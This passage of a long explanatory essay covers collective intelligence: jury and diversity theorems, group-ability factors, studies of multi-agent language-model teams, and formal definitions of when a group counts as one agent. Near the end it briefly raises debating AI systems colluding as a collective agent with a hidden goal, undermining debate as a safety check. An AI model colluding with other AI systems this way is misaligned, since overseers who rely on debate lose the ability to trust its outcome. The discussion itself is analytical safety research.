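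Li and Hai found that adjusting the voting threshold can reduce the losses from wrong decisions. Approving a faulty program may do far more harm than rejecting a good one, so a panel might require five approvals out of seven instead of four. They chose thresholds using half the items and tested them on the other half, varying how much worse one error was than the other. On their scale, majority voting gave an average loss of 60.25. Choosing thresholds to suit the relative harm of the two errors, while treating the votes as independent, reduced it to 52.50. Allowing for the measured correlations between votes reduced it further to 50.77. More than four fifths of the improvement therefore came from accounting for relative harm, without modeling correlations.

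The correlations can also differ between good and bad items, and then unanimous approval can be a bad sign. Suppose all five members of a panel approve 10 per cent of faulty programs because the flaws are too subtle for any of them to notice, and they reject nearly all the rest. If each member independently approves a good program with probability 0.6, all five approve only 8 per cent of good programs. Unanimous approval is then weaker evidence that a program is good than approval by four votes to one.

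A panel gains most when its members make different errors. Halving the correlation between errors in Kohli's main test would raise the nine judges' effective votes from 2.2 to 3.5. Giving the judges different evidence may reduce this correlation, for instance by having each run its own tests on a program. When a developer has enough questions with known answers to identify the best model, using that model alone is often cheaper and more accurate than a vote.

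### Crowd error and diversity

For numerical estimates, the economist Scott Page popularised an identity that relates a crowd's error to the diversity of its guesses. If *c* is the average of the guesses *x*ᵢ and *t* is the true value, then

(*c* − *t*)² = average of (*x*ᵢ − *t*)² − average of (*x*ᵢ − *c*)²

The crowd's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the diversity of the guesses. The fair visitors guessed that the 80-kilo pumpkin weighed 60, 70, 78, 92 and 105 kilos. Their average squared error was 254.6 and the diversity of their guesses was 253.6. The difference is 1, the squared error of their average guess of 81.

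The identity holds for any set of numbers and doesn't require the crowd's members to be independent or competent. The crowd's squared error is therefore never larger than its members' average squared error, but the crowd can still do worse than its best member.

Changing a guess usually changes both the diversity and the average individual error, so the identity doesn't imply that more diversity makes a crowd more accurate, though people sometimes read it that way. If the visitor who said 78 had said 178, diversity would have risen to 1,733.6 and the average individual error to 2,174.6, and the crowd would have been off by 21 kilos instead of 1. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, accuses Page of a basic mathematical error in using the identity to argue for diversity.

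### The Hong–Page theorem

In 2004, Page and Lu Hong published a different result, often summarised as "diversity trumps ability". It concerns people who improve a solution in turn, not people who vote or guess. In an example adapted from Romaniega, four possible designs are worth 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The table shows the value each person or group reaches from each starting design:

| | From 0.25 | From 0.5 | From 0.75 | From 1 | Average |
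|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Ben | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Cleo | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Ben and Cleo | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.81 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ada is the best individual, but she gets stuck at 0.5. Ben can improve that design to 0.75, and Ada can then finish it. A second Ada would get stuck in the same place. Ben and Cleo outperform Ada on average, although Romaniega says that no group without her could do so here.

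Hong and Page's theorem assumes that nobody makes a design worse, that each person sometimes gets stuck short of the best design, and that someone can always improve any design but the best. It also assumes that there is a single best person and that copies of a person achieve no more together than one does alone. Hong and Page concluded that, if the pool and the groups are large enough, a group drawn at random from the pool will outperform an equally large group of the pool's best individuals.

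In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected that the theorem was false as stated. It needed the further assumption that no two solutions are equally good, since otherwise people could move between equally good solutions without making progress. She called the corrected theorem trivial and illustrated its proof with a die whose six faces stand for six problem solvers. Fifty throws will almost certainly include all six solvers, who together always succeed. In 10,000 throws, the best solver will come up more than fifty times, so the "best fifty" are fifty copies of one solver, who sometimes fails. The theorem therefore compares everyone with many copies of one person. An employer can't hire copies of an applicant, and in a task such as painting a house, even identical workers would help by dividing the work.

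Hong and Page had also run a simulation in which ten randomly chosen search programs outperformed the ten best of 6,840. Thompson reproduced the result but found that groups chosen to be as diverse as possible, by Hong and Page's own measure, did worse than a typical random group. She concluded that the random groups succeeded because of randomness, not diversity.

*Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) replies that her mathematical criticisms are incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, but calls her point about randomness valuable. *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) defends diversity as the explanation and argues that her test shows why diversity needs a clearer measure. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, Grim, Singer and colleagues found that the result depends on how randomly good solutions are scattered, and they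 advise against interpreting it too broadly. The philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson draws the modest lesson that "choose the best individuals" isn't true by definition.

The small example is enough to prove that lesson, despite Thompson's objections. She is right that the theorem's conclusion follows almost entirely from its assumptions, so its use depends on where they hold. The most demanding assumption is that everyone can recognise an improvement. Programmers with a reliable set of tests come close to meeting it, but the 15 models in the Colombian study didn't. Together they would have scored 0.984 if each had been able to recognise the right answer when another model gave it.

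### The question comes from outside

All of these results assume that the question has a right answer that doesn't depend on the vote. Some decisions have no such answer, and for others it is unclear what would count as one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the right choice in a presidential election might be the candidate who would best promote the public good or the one who would best satisfy citizens' preferences. Nobody can say whether the majority was right without first settling which standard applies.

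Even when the question is clear, the theorems give only the group's accuracy in answering it. They don't guarantee that its answers to connected questions will be consistent, or describe how a group chooses its questions or acts on the answers. Kohli chose the sentences that the nine judges compared, and the panel had nothing to do after it voted. An observer could predict many of the panel's verdicts from its record without attributing any goal to it.

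## Measuring the ability of a group

Kohli's panel of nine judges only voted. Most groups do several kinds of work, and a committee that votes well may still write a poor report. Psychologists found long ago that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so a single score captures much of the difference in how people perform. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Anita Woolley and colleagues tested whether the same is true of groups.

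### One score from many tasks

Suppose 40 groups each do five tasks. Researchers first rescale the scores on each task to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, because points in a word puzzle and points in a negotiation have no common unit. They then look for the weighted sum of the five scores that varies most between groups, using weights whose squares add up to 1. This sum is the first principal component, the simplest version of a general factor. If every pair of *k* tasks has the same positive correlation *r*, the best weights are all equal and the sum has variance

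1 + (*k* − 1)*r*

With five tasks and a correlation of 0.3, the factor explains 2.2 of the rescaled scores' total variance of 5, or 44 per cent. A group that is one standard deviation above average on every task is about 1.5 standard deviations above average on the factor.

Such percentages should be compared with what unrelated tasks would give. Five unrelated tasks would give 20 per cent in a very large sample. With only 40 groups, they would give about 30 per cent, because the method picks up correlations that arise by chance.

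Woolley and colleagues ran two studies with 699 people in groups of two to five. In one, 40 groups of three did tasks that included visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgments and bargaining over limited resources. The general factor explained 43 per cent of the variance in performance, and groups that scored higher on it tended to play better draughts against a computer (a correlation of 0.52). In the other study, of 152 groups, the factor explained 44 per cent.

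The factor correlated only weakly with the average intelligence of a group's members (0.15) and with that of the most intelligent member (0.19). It correlated more strongly with the members' average skill at reading emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26). Groups in which a few people did most of the talking scored lower (−0.41), and groups with more women scored higher (0.23), largely because the women were better at reading emotions.

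Other psychologists disputed these findings. In *Smart Groups of Smart People* (2017), Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta ran three studies with 312 people and found that individual IQ accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups. They found no benefit from having more women or from taking turns. Also in 2017, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed earlier data and argued that the evidence for a general factor was weak. Some of the correlations between tasks could have come from groups that made little effort on any of them.

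*Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups*, by Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues (2021), pooled 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It again found a general factor, and how a group worked together predicted its score better than its members' individual skill did. The pooled data far exceed what the critics had, so the factor itself looks fairly secure. Its cause is less certain, because able members could make a group good at everything without any special talent for working together, and because Woolley helped to write both the original paper and the largest defence of it.

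A group's score on the factor also compares it only with other groups. A group could beat nine out of ten others and still do worse than one of its own members would alone.

### The average member and the best member

Suppose Ada scores 80 on a test and Ben and Cleo score 60 each. Working together, they score 70. The group beats its members' average score of 66.7 but falls short of the best-member benchmark by 10 points, or 12.5 per cent of Ada's score.

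The "best member" of a group can mean several things. If Ada knows the answers to the first half of an exam and Ben knows the answers to the second half, the best member scores 50 per cent, but someone who always knew which of them to trust would score 100. When someone can check the results, we can also compare a team of five with the best result from five people working separately. This standard is much harder to beat than one person's typical score, and it is fairer because both sides use five people.

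Human teams usually beat their average member. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) reviews psychological studies in which teams generally did as well as their expert when they knew who the expert was. The paper then tests AI teams in the same way.

### Teams that compromise with their experts

In these tests, four language models discussed a problem for four rounds and then voted. Some of the problems came from psychology. In one, the team ranked 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash landing on the Moon, and in another, it ranked 15 items by how useful they would be after a fire on a yacht. One model received an expert's reasons for the correct ranking. A team's error was the distance between each item's position in the team's ranking and its correct position, added up over all the items.

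On the Moon task, teams' error was 79 per cent higher than their expert's when they didn't know who the expert was, and 82 per cent higher when they did. On the yacht task, the figures were 56 and 59 per cent. Given the margins of error, naming the expert made no detectable difference on either task. In the transcripts, the other agents tended to compromise. After one expert explained why a heating unit should not move up the list, another agent proposed moving it up a little less. Teams that compromised more did worse, and teams of eight did worse relative to their expert than teams of two. Compromising also protected teams from a saboteur, because it diluted the saboteur's bad ranking.

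The models in these tasks were Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, which were small and are now old. Pappu and colleagues also gave stronger models 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Benchmark | Team, expert unknown | Team, expert known | Best member | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.0 | 86.0 | 86.5 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 76.0 | 83.0 | 78.0 | 88.8 |
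| SimpleQA | 51.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 28.0 | 36.0 | 29.0 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 63.0 | 75.0 | 73.5 | 79.0 |

The paper's results don't support its conclusion that teams underperform by 6.3 to 41.1 per cent even when they know who the expert is. Those percentages are for teams that did not know, and they measure the distance from the last column, not from the best member. Teams that knew the expert on each question beat their best member on four of the five benchmarks. Teams that didn't know fell short of their best member on all five, but by no more than two points except in mathematics, and a two-point difference on 100 questions could easily be luck.

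Knowing the expert was a large advantage, since the researchers had chosen one separately for each question by checking who did best on it, which no single member knew. The last column is therefore the better comparison for these teams, and they fell short of it by between 4 and 24 per cent. Some of that gap is unavoidable because the column also counts lucky guesses, as in the Colombian law test. On three of the five benchmarks, telling teams who the expert was closed more than half the gap. In the ranking tasks, then, teams failed to make full use of an expert they could identify, while on the benchmark questions finding the expert was often the larger problem.

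### When a second agent is worth having

A team of four also costs more to run than one agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, giving each the same tools, instructions and total number of steps. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their outputs without checking them. Centralised teams had a manager, decentralised teams debated as equals, and hybrid teams had a manager but could also talk among themselves. The study tested these five arrangements with up to nine models on each of six benchmarks, for a total of 260 combinations.

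| Benchmark | Most successful kind of team | Least successful kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web browsing | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Terminal commands | +2% | −19% |
| Software repair | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

The percentages show the change from a single agent's average score. Financial analysis divides well, because one agent can read regulatory filings while another reads the news. Making an object in Minecraft divides less well, because it may take three steps in a fixed order. In one example, a centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, so only a third agent did necessary work.

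*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, revises an earlier version of the study. The most reliable predictor of whether a team helps is how well a single agent does. If a single agent scores above a threshold, which the earlier version put at about 45 per cent, extra agents are unlikely to improve the result. This rule was right for 94 per cent of the combinations from the software and terminal benchmarks that Kim and colleagues used to check it. How much teams multiply errors, in combination with the single agent's score, was the one other effect that survived a stricter statistical test (*p* = 0.030). The earlier version also reported that tasks with many tools suffer more from coordination costs, but the published abstract doesn't list this among the effects that hold up.

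The full statistical model explains 37 per cent of the variation in scores. It does better at choosing between the five arrangements, picking the best one in 87 per cent of the combinations held back for testing. But with only six benchmarks, it is hard to separate the effect of a good single agent from the effect of the task. For example, Minecraft planning was among the tasks where single agents did well, and it also had the least work to divide among agents.

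Other studies had similar results. *TeamBench* (2026), another project involving Kim, found that teams improved results when a single agent struggled and worsened them when it was already doing well. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* describes a test in which the best coding agents lost nearly half their capability when two of them shared the work. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* covers another Stanford study, which attributes most of the apparent advantage of AI teams to their greater use of computing power, with some important exceptions.

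### Two million agents and few replies

All these teams had to work together on a task. MoltBook, a social media platform for AI agents, has more than two million members who don't have to do anything. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) posted problems there from accounts that looked like ordinary members and recorded what happened. They counted the group as collectively intelligent only if its answer was better than the one its best member gave working alone.

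The test posts had three levels of difficulty. The hardest contained problems from tests such as Humanity's Last Exam, the next level required agents to combine facts from several contributors, and the easiest required them only to continue a count. The society did far worse on the hardest problems than a single leading model. Agents rarely tried to combine the scattered facts, but those that did often succeeded. Most of the counting posts got no reply.

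Li and colleagues conclude that the agents lack interaction rather than ability. This is a fair reading of the results on the two easier levels. But people on a human forum would probably also ignore most strangers who asked them to count, so the test measures what this society does by default, not what the same agents could do if they had a reason to cooperate.

### Better rules or better reasoners

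If a team of agents performs poorly, its designer can use a stronger model or change how the agents share information. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) compares these two remedies using Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

In one puzzle, 16 cards each ruled out some of 12 possible answers, and together they left only one. Under Han's rules, four small models each copied out four different cards. A program checked the copies against the originals and collected them in a table, and another call to the small model chose the answer. This arrangement beat the large model, which had the same cards and number of calls but no such rules, by 58 percentage points. When three small models copied two cards each, accuracy was 26 per cent. When they copied four each, it was 96 per cent, although some cards still went to more than one model and others to none. With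 four models and no overlaps, it was 100 per cent.

In another puzzle, several reports contained the same mistake. Votes and debates repeated it, but with a rule that checked each report against the record, the small model scored 68 points higher than the large one. Han also kept the procedure but corrupted the information it relied on. In one test, where a single report was false, checking only its format gave accuracy 50 points lower than checking its content. The benefit therefore came from accurate checking, not from extra steps.

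Han built these puzzles around faults that rules could repair, and a program did much of the repair work, so the size of the gains is weak evidence of how much rules would help with ordinary tasks. Rules also helped less when agents had to keep a shared record up to date, where accurate updating rules had a clear advantage over broken ones for only one of three models. Han finds that rules lose their value if a stronger model can do the same work directly. Many current models could collect 16 clues without the help that the 8-billion-parameter model needed.

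### Teams that beat their best member

By the autumn of 2026, several teams had passed the harder test of outperforming the same number of agents working separately. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, a study from Microsoft Research and Berkeley, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 a shared folder but no manager or roles. Each agent had to try a different approach, post its results, and adopt another agent's approach only if that approach had clearly done better.

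These teams played ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 video games without instructions. Three communicating agents completed 4.6 per cent of games, while the best of three separate agents completed 1.4 per cent. With five agents, the figures were 8.0 and 2.2 per cent, and matching the team would have taken 33 separate agents. All 64 agents that tried one of the games alone failed, but teams of five completed it in 65 per cent of their attempts. Five tries by themselves would not explain this difference. If a lone agent had even a 5 per cent chance of completing the game, 64 failures in a row would be unlikely, and the best of five would still succeed only 23 per cent of the time.

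The overall gain came from four games, since this model could not complete most of the 25 however its agents were arranged. Newer models complete such games easily. The teams used nearly twice as many tokens (the units of text that a model produces) as the same number of separate agents, but matching a team's success with more separate agents would have taken about four or five times as many tokens as the team used. When few tokens were available, the separate agents did better, because the teams had not yet gained enough from coordinating to make up for the tokens it used.

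Teams also did better on longer projects. In 96 hours, four GPT-5.6 Sol agents shrank a program that recognises handwritten digits to 1,957 bytes at the required accuracy. The best agent working separately reached 3,160 bytes, and the best human solution was 2,461 bytes. On a benchmark of terminal tasks, however, a pair of communicating agents did no better than two separate tries. Park and colleagues suggest that those tasks gave the agents no reliable way to tell which of two partial solutions was better.

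*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 tasks on which a program could score every attempt, including writing fast code for graphics chips and formalising a mathematical proof. Teams of ten copies of one model shared a forum for 12 hours. The average team beat the best of ten separate agents on eight of the tasks. With 100 agents, the best of ten teams beat the best of 100 separate agents on ten of the 12.

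They explain this with a simple model. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of *N* independent attempts has an expected score of

μ + σ*a*ₙ

where *a*ₙ is the expected highest of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0 for one attempt, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100. On a task that involved classifying the nodes of a network, single agents averaged 52.1 points with a standard deviation of 11.8, and teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The model therefore predicts 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 = 81.7 for the best of 100 agents and 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 = 92.1 for the best of ten teams. That is a gain of 13 per cent, and the measured gain was 17 per cent.

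The formula also explains why putting 100 agents in one team is a poor use of them. The team makes only one attempt, so it can't benefit from a lucky result among several and has to rely on a high average. Wang and colleagues compared ten teams of ten with one team of 100 on four tasks, and the ten smaller teams did better on all four, by between 8 and 30 per cent. They had few runs of the largest teams, and the forum's index showed those teams only some of the posts, so better software might narrow the gap. The model correctly predicted whether teams would win on nine of the 12 tasks. It did badly where scores were far from normally distributed, for example because many lone agents failed completely.

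### Ten thousand agents and a proof

The most famous success of an AI team has no comparison group. In September 2026, about 10,000 agents at OpenAI proved that a smoothly moving fluid can develop infinite speeds under the Navier–Stokes equations, which settled one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the proof took about 88 hours, 2.7 million messages and 130 billion tokens. Nearly 100 agents had already solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours.

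OpenAI's staff did some of the organising. They gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem and encouraged them to try different approaches. After the related problem was solved, staff moved agents over from other projects and gave them the solution. They also used another AI system to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that found the proof had received this help.

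Noam Brown, who works on teams of agents at OpenAI, gives most of the credit to the model. "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," he said in an interview quoted by the newsletter Understanding AI. He thought that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI had not run that experiment because of the cost. His figure is an informed opinion. Measuring the team's share would be hard because, if the model and the team were both necessary, there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them.

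Anthropic has tested how performance changes with the number of agents. Understanding AI, citing the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks), says that most of the improvement came from going from 1 agent to 10. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time, so the additional agents mainly increased speed in this test.

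A group may not even be faster than a single agent. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), an AI manager with up to eight specialists did better than a single agent on research tasks when given 5, 10 or 20 minutes, but worse when given 3, because planning and hiring took up too much of the time. The coding teams in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) wrote better programs than a single agent but took longer and cost more.

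### The price of speed

Economists describe this trade-off with an exponent called λ. If *N* workers get through a task *N*^λ times as fast as one worker, λ = 1 means that doubling the workers halves the time. With a lower λ, they get in each other's way, and economists call this "stepping on toes". Suppose a task would take one agent 100 hours:

| | λ = 1 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time with 10 agents | 10 hours | 20 hours | 32 hours |
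| Time with 100 agents | 1 hour | 4 hours | 10 hours |
| Total work by 100 agents | 100 agent-hours | 398 agent-hours | 1,000 agent-hours |

According to Understanding AI, Oxford researcher Toby Ord estimated that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents. This is close to economists' estimates for human teams. At λ = 0.5, finishing a task in a tenth of the time takes 100 agents and ten times the total work.

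If the same range applied to the Navier–Stokes proof, 1,000 agents would have needed 12 to 18 days instead of fewer than four, and a single agent would have needed one to six years. That fits Brown's view that the model mattered most. But Ord's estimate was for a different model, and nobody knows whether λ stays the same from one agent to 10,000.

The exponent also applies only to tasks that one agent would eventually finish, so it can't describe the game that 64 agents working alone failed to complete. It can't describe tasks on which adding agents lowers the score either, as in Minecraft planning.

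### Which teams will win?

In the experiments where teams succeeded, a single agent usually left plenty of room for improvement, something outside the team could score partial progress, and the budget was large enough to cover coordination. These patterns come from particular experiments and don't always hold. On Humanity's Last Exam, the best member of the team that Pappu and colleagues tested was right only 29 per cent of the time, well below the 45 per cent threshold, yet the team still did no better than that member when it didn't know who the expert was.

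It is also unclear when a manager helps a team. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, the largest gain came from using a manager, on financial analysis. When Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with a manager, teams did worse than separate agents on all three reported tasks, because workers had to wait for instructions and could share discoveries only through the manager. Either result is easy to explain afterwards, but no existing theory would have predicted both from a description of the tasks.

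The older theorems don't fill the gap. Condorcet's theorem covers votes, but the members of these teams build on each other's work. Hong and Page's theorem comes closer, since an automatic scorer lets every agent recognise an improvement, but under its assumptions copies of one problem solver can't gain from working together. The teams that beat their best member in autumn 2026 were copies of one model, and they found different things because each run of a model goes differently.

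A designer can use the formula for the best of *N* attempts to judge whether a team is worth its cost, but only after learning the team's average score and how much its scores vary. For a new task, that means running the team a few times first.

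## When a group can be treated as one agent

By Dennett's test, a group is an agent if people can predict much of what it does by attributing beliefs and goals to it. A team that solves problems better than any of its members may still not be an agent. List and Pettit argued from voting paradoxes that some groups are agents, but their argument doesn't show how to check a particular group. Jørgensen and colleagues turn Dennett's test into a mathematical definition.

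### Predicting the effects of interventions

A group might act as if it had a goal by coincidence, or only while conditions stay the same. The definition therefore also requires the goal to predict how the group would behave if someone changed its circumstances.

This requires a causal model. Suppose a bakery sees a weather forecast each morning, decides how many loaves to bake, and sells some of them. The model has variables for the forecast, the number of loaves and sales, with arrows from causes to effects. Each variable has a rule that determines its value from its direct causes and chance. The rule for loaves is the bakery's policy, such as "bake 100 if the forecast is dry and 60 if it is wet". A mechanism variable represents one of these rules, such as the bakery's policy or its customers' buying habits.

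A bakery that bakes fewer loaves on wet days is only following its policy. If customers start buying more bread in the rain and the bakery switches to 120 loaves on wet days, it has changed its policy. In the model, the mechanism for the bakery's decisions has responded to a change in the mechanism for customer demand.

A causal game is a causal model in which some variables are decisions and players have utilities. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) adds mechanism variables and "rationality relations" to such games. A rationality relation lists the policies a rational player could adopt for each setting of the other mechanisms. The most common relation, best response, lists the policies with the highest expected utility. A decision belongs to an agent with utility function *U* if its policy is on the list for *U* however the other mechanisms are set.

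Causal abstraction compares a detailed model with a simpler one. A detailed model of the bakery might include an owner, two bakers and someone who orders flour, while the simple model has a single decision-maker. Two translations link them. The first, τ, converts outcomes, for instance by adding up the loaves from two ovens. The second, ω, converts interventions, so that a bonus to both bakers for fresh bread might become a change in what the bakery wants. The simple model is a valid abstraction if, for every intervention *y* that ω covers, these two have the same probabilities:

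τ(outcome of the detailed model after *y*) and the outcome of the simple model after ω(*y*)

An abstraction from a detailed model to a simpler one is "strong" if every possible setting of the simpler model's mechanisms also corresponds to some intervention in the detailed model. A group is a collective agent if there is a valid abstraction in which a single rational agent replaces the group.

### The actor and the critic

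Many AI systems that learn by trial and error have two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor's utility is the reward the critic predicts for the chosen action. The critic's utility depends on how close that prediction is to the actual reward. Neither part maximises the actual reward, because the actor gets high utility from a high but false prediction and the critic gets it from accurately predicting failure.

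*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) discusses a puzzle about actor-critic systems that goes back to Paul Christiano. Researchers use causal diagrams to work out what an AI system has an incentive to influence. The standard method for single agents finds that neither the actor nor the critic has an incentive to influence the state of the world, although the system as a whole seems to have one. The paper answers that the method doesn't apply to a diagram with two agents, and suggests a coarser diagram with one. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the coarser diagram is a strong abstraction of the detailed one.

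For example, a cleaning robot can sweep, which leaves the room clean with probability 0.7, or wait, which leaves it clean with probability 0.2. It gets a reward with probability 0.9 if the room is clean and 0.1 if it is dirty. The critic predicts a reward with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 for sweeping and 0.26 for waiting, so the actor sweeps. If the designer swaps the two reward probabilities, the predictions become 0.34 and 0.74, and the actor waits. A single agent that maximised the actual reward would do the same in both cases, and the proof covers every other choice of probabilities. If the designer swapped the reward probabilities but froze the critic's predictions, the actor would keep sweeping, so the goal of maximising reward belongs to the actor and critic together and not to the actor.

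The simple model has no variable for the critic, so ω doesn't cover interventions on the critic. If someone reversed the critic's predictions, the actor would choose the worse action, and the simple model could not represent why.

The proof also assumes that the critic predicts correctly for both actions, although its utility depends only on its prediction for the action the actor takes. Suppose it correctly predicts 0.26 for waiting but wrongly predicts 0.1 for sweeping. The actor then waits, and neither part can gain by changing alone. This is an equilibrium, but a reward maximiser would sweep. Real learning systems reduce the risk of settling in such an equilibrium by occasionally trying actions that look worse.

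### Five countries and 1,000 voters

Other groups may fit the description of a single agent only approximately. To measure how well it fits, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who vote on how much their own country pollutes. Citizens benefit from their country's pollution, *q*, up to a point, and suffer from the world total, *Q*:

utility = *aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²

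The numbers *a*, *b* and *d* vary between citizens. The researchers lowered *a* by different amounts for different people, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated the new equilibrium.

In the simple model, each country is one agent with a utility function of the same form. A neural network learned from 1,000 interventions how to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' preferences. The researchers then tested it on 500 more, against a baseline that always predicted the pollution levels from before any intervention. The table gives the average absolute errors, added up over the five countries:

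| Voting mechanism | Baseline's error | Model's error | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) | 1.254 | 0.062 | −95.0% |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | −88.6% |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | +9.3% |

Under VCG, citizens report their preferences, payments give them a reason to be honest, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility. The citizens' utilities add up to *Aq* − *Bq*² − *DQ*², where *A*, *B* and *D* are the sums of the citizens' individual coefficients. Each country therefore fits the assumed type of agent exactly, and the remaining error comes from the network's imperfect learning.

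Under median voting, each country adopts the median of its citizens' preferred levels. The median citizen may differ from one intervention to another, so the country has no obvious utility function. But the smallest country has 99 citizens, and with that many the median probably moves smoothly enough for a single agent to imitate it.

Under the third mechanism, each country picks one citizen at random and follows that person's preferences. Citizens' values of *a* range from 0.35 to 0.65, while the interventions lower *a* by at most 0.1, so the result depends heavily on who is picked and nobody could predict it accurately before the draw. After the draw, each country behaves exactly like a single agent, its dictator. Describing the country as one agent still fails because it may be a different agent after every draw.

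The two successes are weaker evidence of agency than their percentages suggest. The baseline is a constant guess, and the researchers did not compare the model with one that had no agents in it. The simple model can also fit any outcome. In its equilibrium, each country's pollution is

*q* = α/2 − δ*Q*

where α is *A*/*B* and δ is *D*/*B*. The researchers estimated δ beforehand, but the network sets every country's α using the changes to all 1,000 citizens. Whatever the five pollution levels are, α = 2(*q* + δ*Q*) reproduces them. A country that set its pollution by some arbitrary formula would fit just as well, provided the network could learn the formula. A stricter test would let each country's α depend only on its own citizens, then check whether the model predicted how the country responded when others polluted more. For VCG, the algebra settles the question without a simulation.

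### Members that never adapt

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that some groups can't be "non-trivial agents", meaning agents whose policy differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. The simple model must be a strong abstraction of the detailed one, and two conditions must hold:

- The members' policies stay the same whatever happens to the other mechanisms.
- The simple model never merges different observations that the group might respond to.

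The group's policy then never changes either.

Three trading programs that follow the same fixed script, selling if a price falls by more than 10 per cent, can't together form a non-trivial agent. They react to prices, but their script stays the same however the market works. The second condition excludes changes of policy that are only apparent. If the market became more volatile, a larger share of price falls would exceed 10 per cent, so the programs would sell after a larger share of them. If the simple model recorded only whether the price fell, the group would seem to have changed its policy although no member had.

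Jørgensen and colleagues hope that results like this could provide assurance about debate, a safety method in which AI systems argue against each other. Debate depends on the systems being real opponents and could fail if they formed a collective agent with some other goal. But debaters that adapt their strategies violate the first condition, so this proposition can't rule out collusion between them. Members that meet the condition aren't non-trivial agents themselves, so the proposition doesn't cover most of the groups that people worry about.

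### Constant utilities and the choice of mechanisms

The definition may also count too many things as agents, because a constant utility function fits anything a group does. The paper's non-triviality condition is meant to prevent this, but it excludes only policies that never change.

Matching pennies illustrates the gap. Alice wants the coins to match, and Bob wants them to differ. If a match on heads becomes worth twice as much to Alice as a match on tails, and a loss is still worth nothing, Bob's equilibrium strategy is to show heads a third of the time instead of half. The pair's policy has changed, but a constant utility function fits it both before and after. The pair is therefore formally a non-trivial agent, even though Jørgensen and colleagues accept that a constant utility function makes only empty predictions. Their condition would be stronger if it also required the utility function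 to rule out some of the group's possible policies.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) raises a different problem about *Discovering Agents*, which also relies on mechanism variables. Kenton and colleagues didn't define what makes a variable a mechanism, and their method can find an agent in one diagram of a system but not in another. A soap film, for example, takes the shape with the smallest area that its wire frame allows. If the diagram treats the frame as something the film reacts to, the film follows one fixed rule and is at most a trivial agent. If the diagram treats the frame's shape as a mechanism, the film's "policy" changes whenever someone bends the wire, and the method identifies the film as an agent with the very precise goal of minimising its area.

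The same choice arises for a team of language models whose training is finished. If a model's policy is its whole rule for turning text into more text, the policy is fixed, and the proposition about members that never adapt may apply. But if new instructions count as a change of mechanism, the models adapt every time they receive them.

MacDermott and colleagues also object that the earlier method needs variables that represent utilities. Jørgensen and colleagues avoid this by defining a utility as a function of ordinary variables. If one agent wants more bicycles in the world and another wants fewer, the model needs only one variable, the number of bicycles.

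### How the members reason

In Hi-Lo, Alice and Bob share a utility function and both want to meet at the good café. If each gives a best response to the other and neither chooses at random, they may end up at either the good café or the dull one. A single agent with the same utility function would always choose the good café. The two models allow different outcomes, so the pair isn't a collective agent with that utility function.

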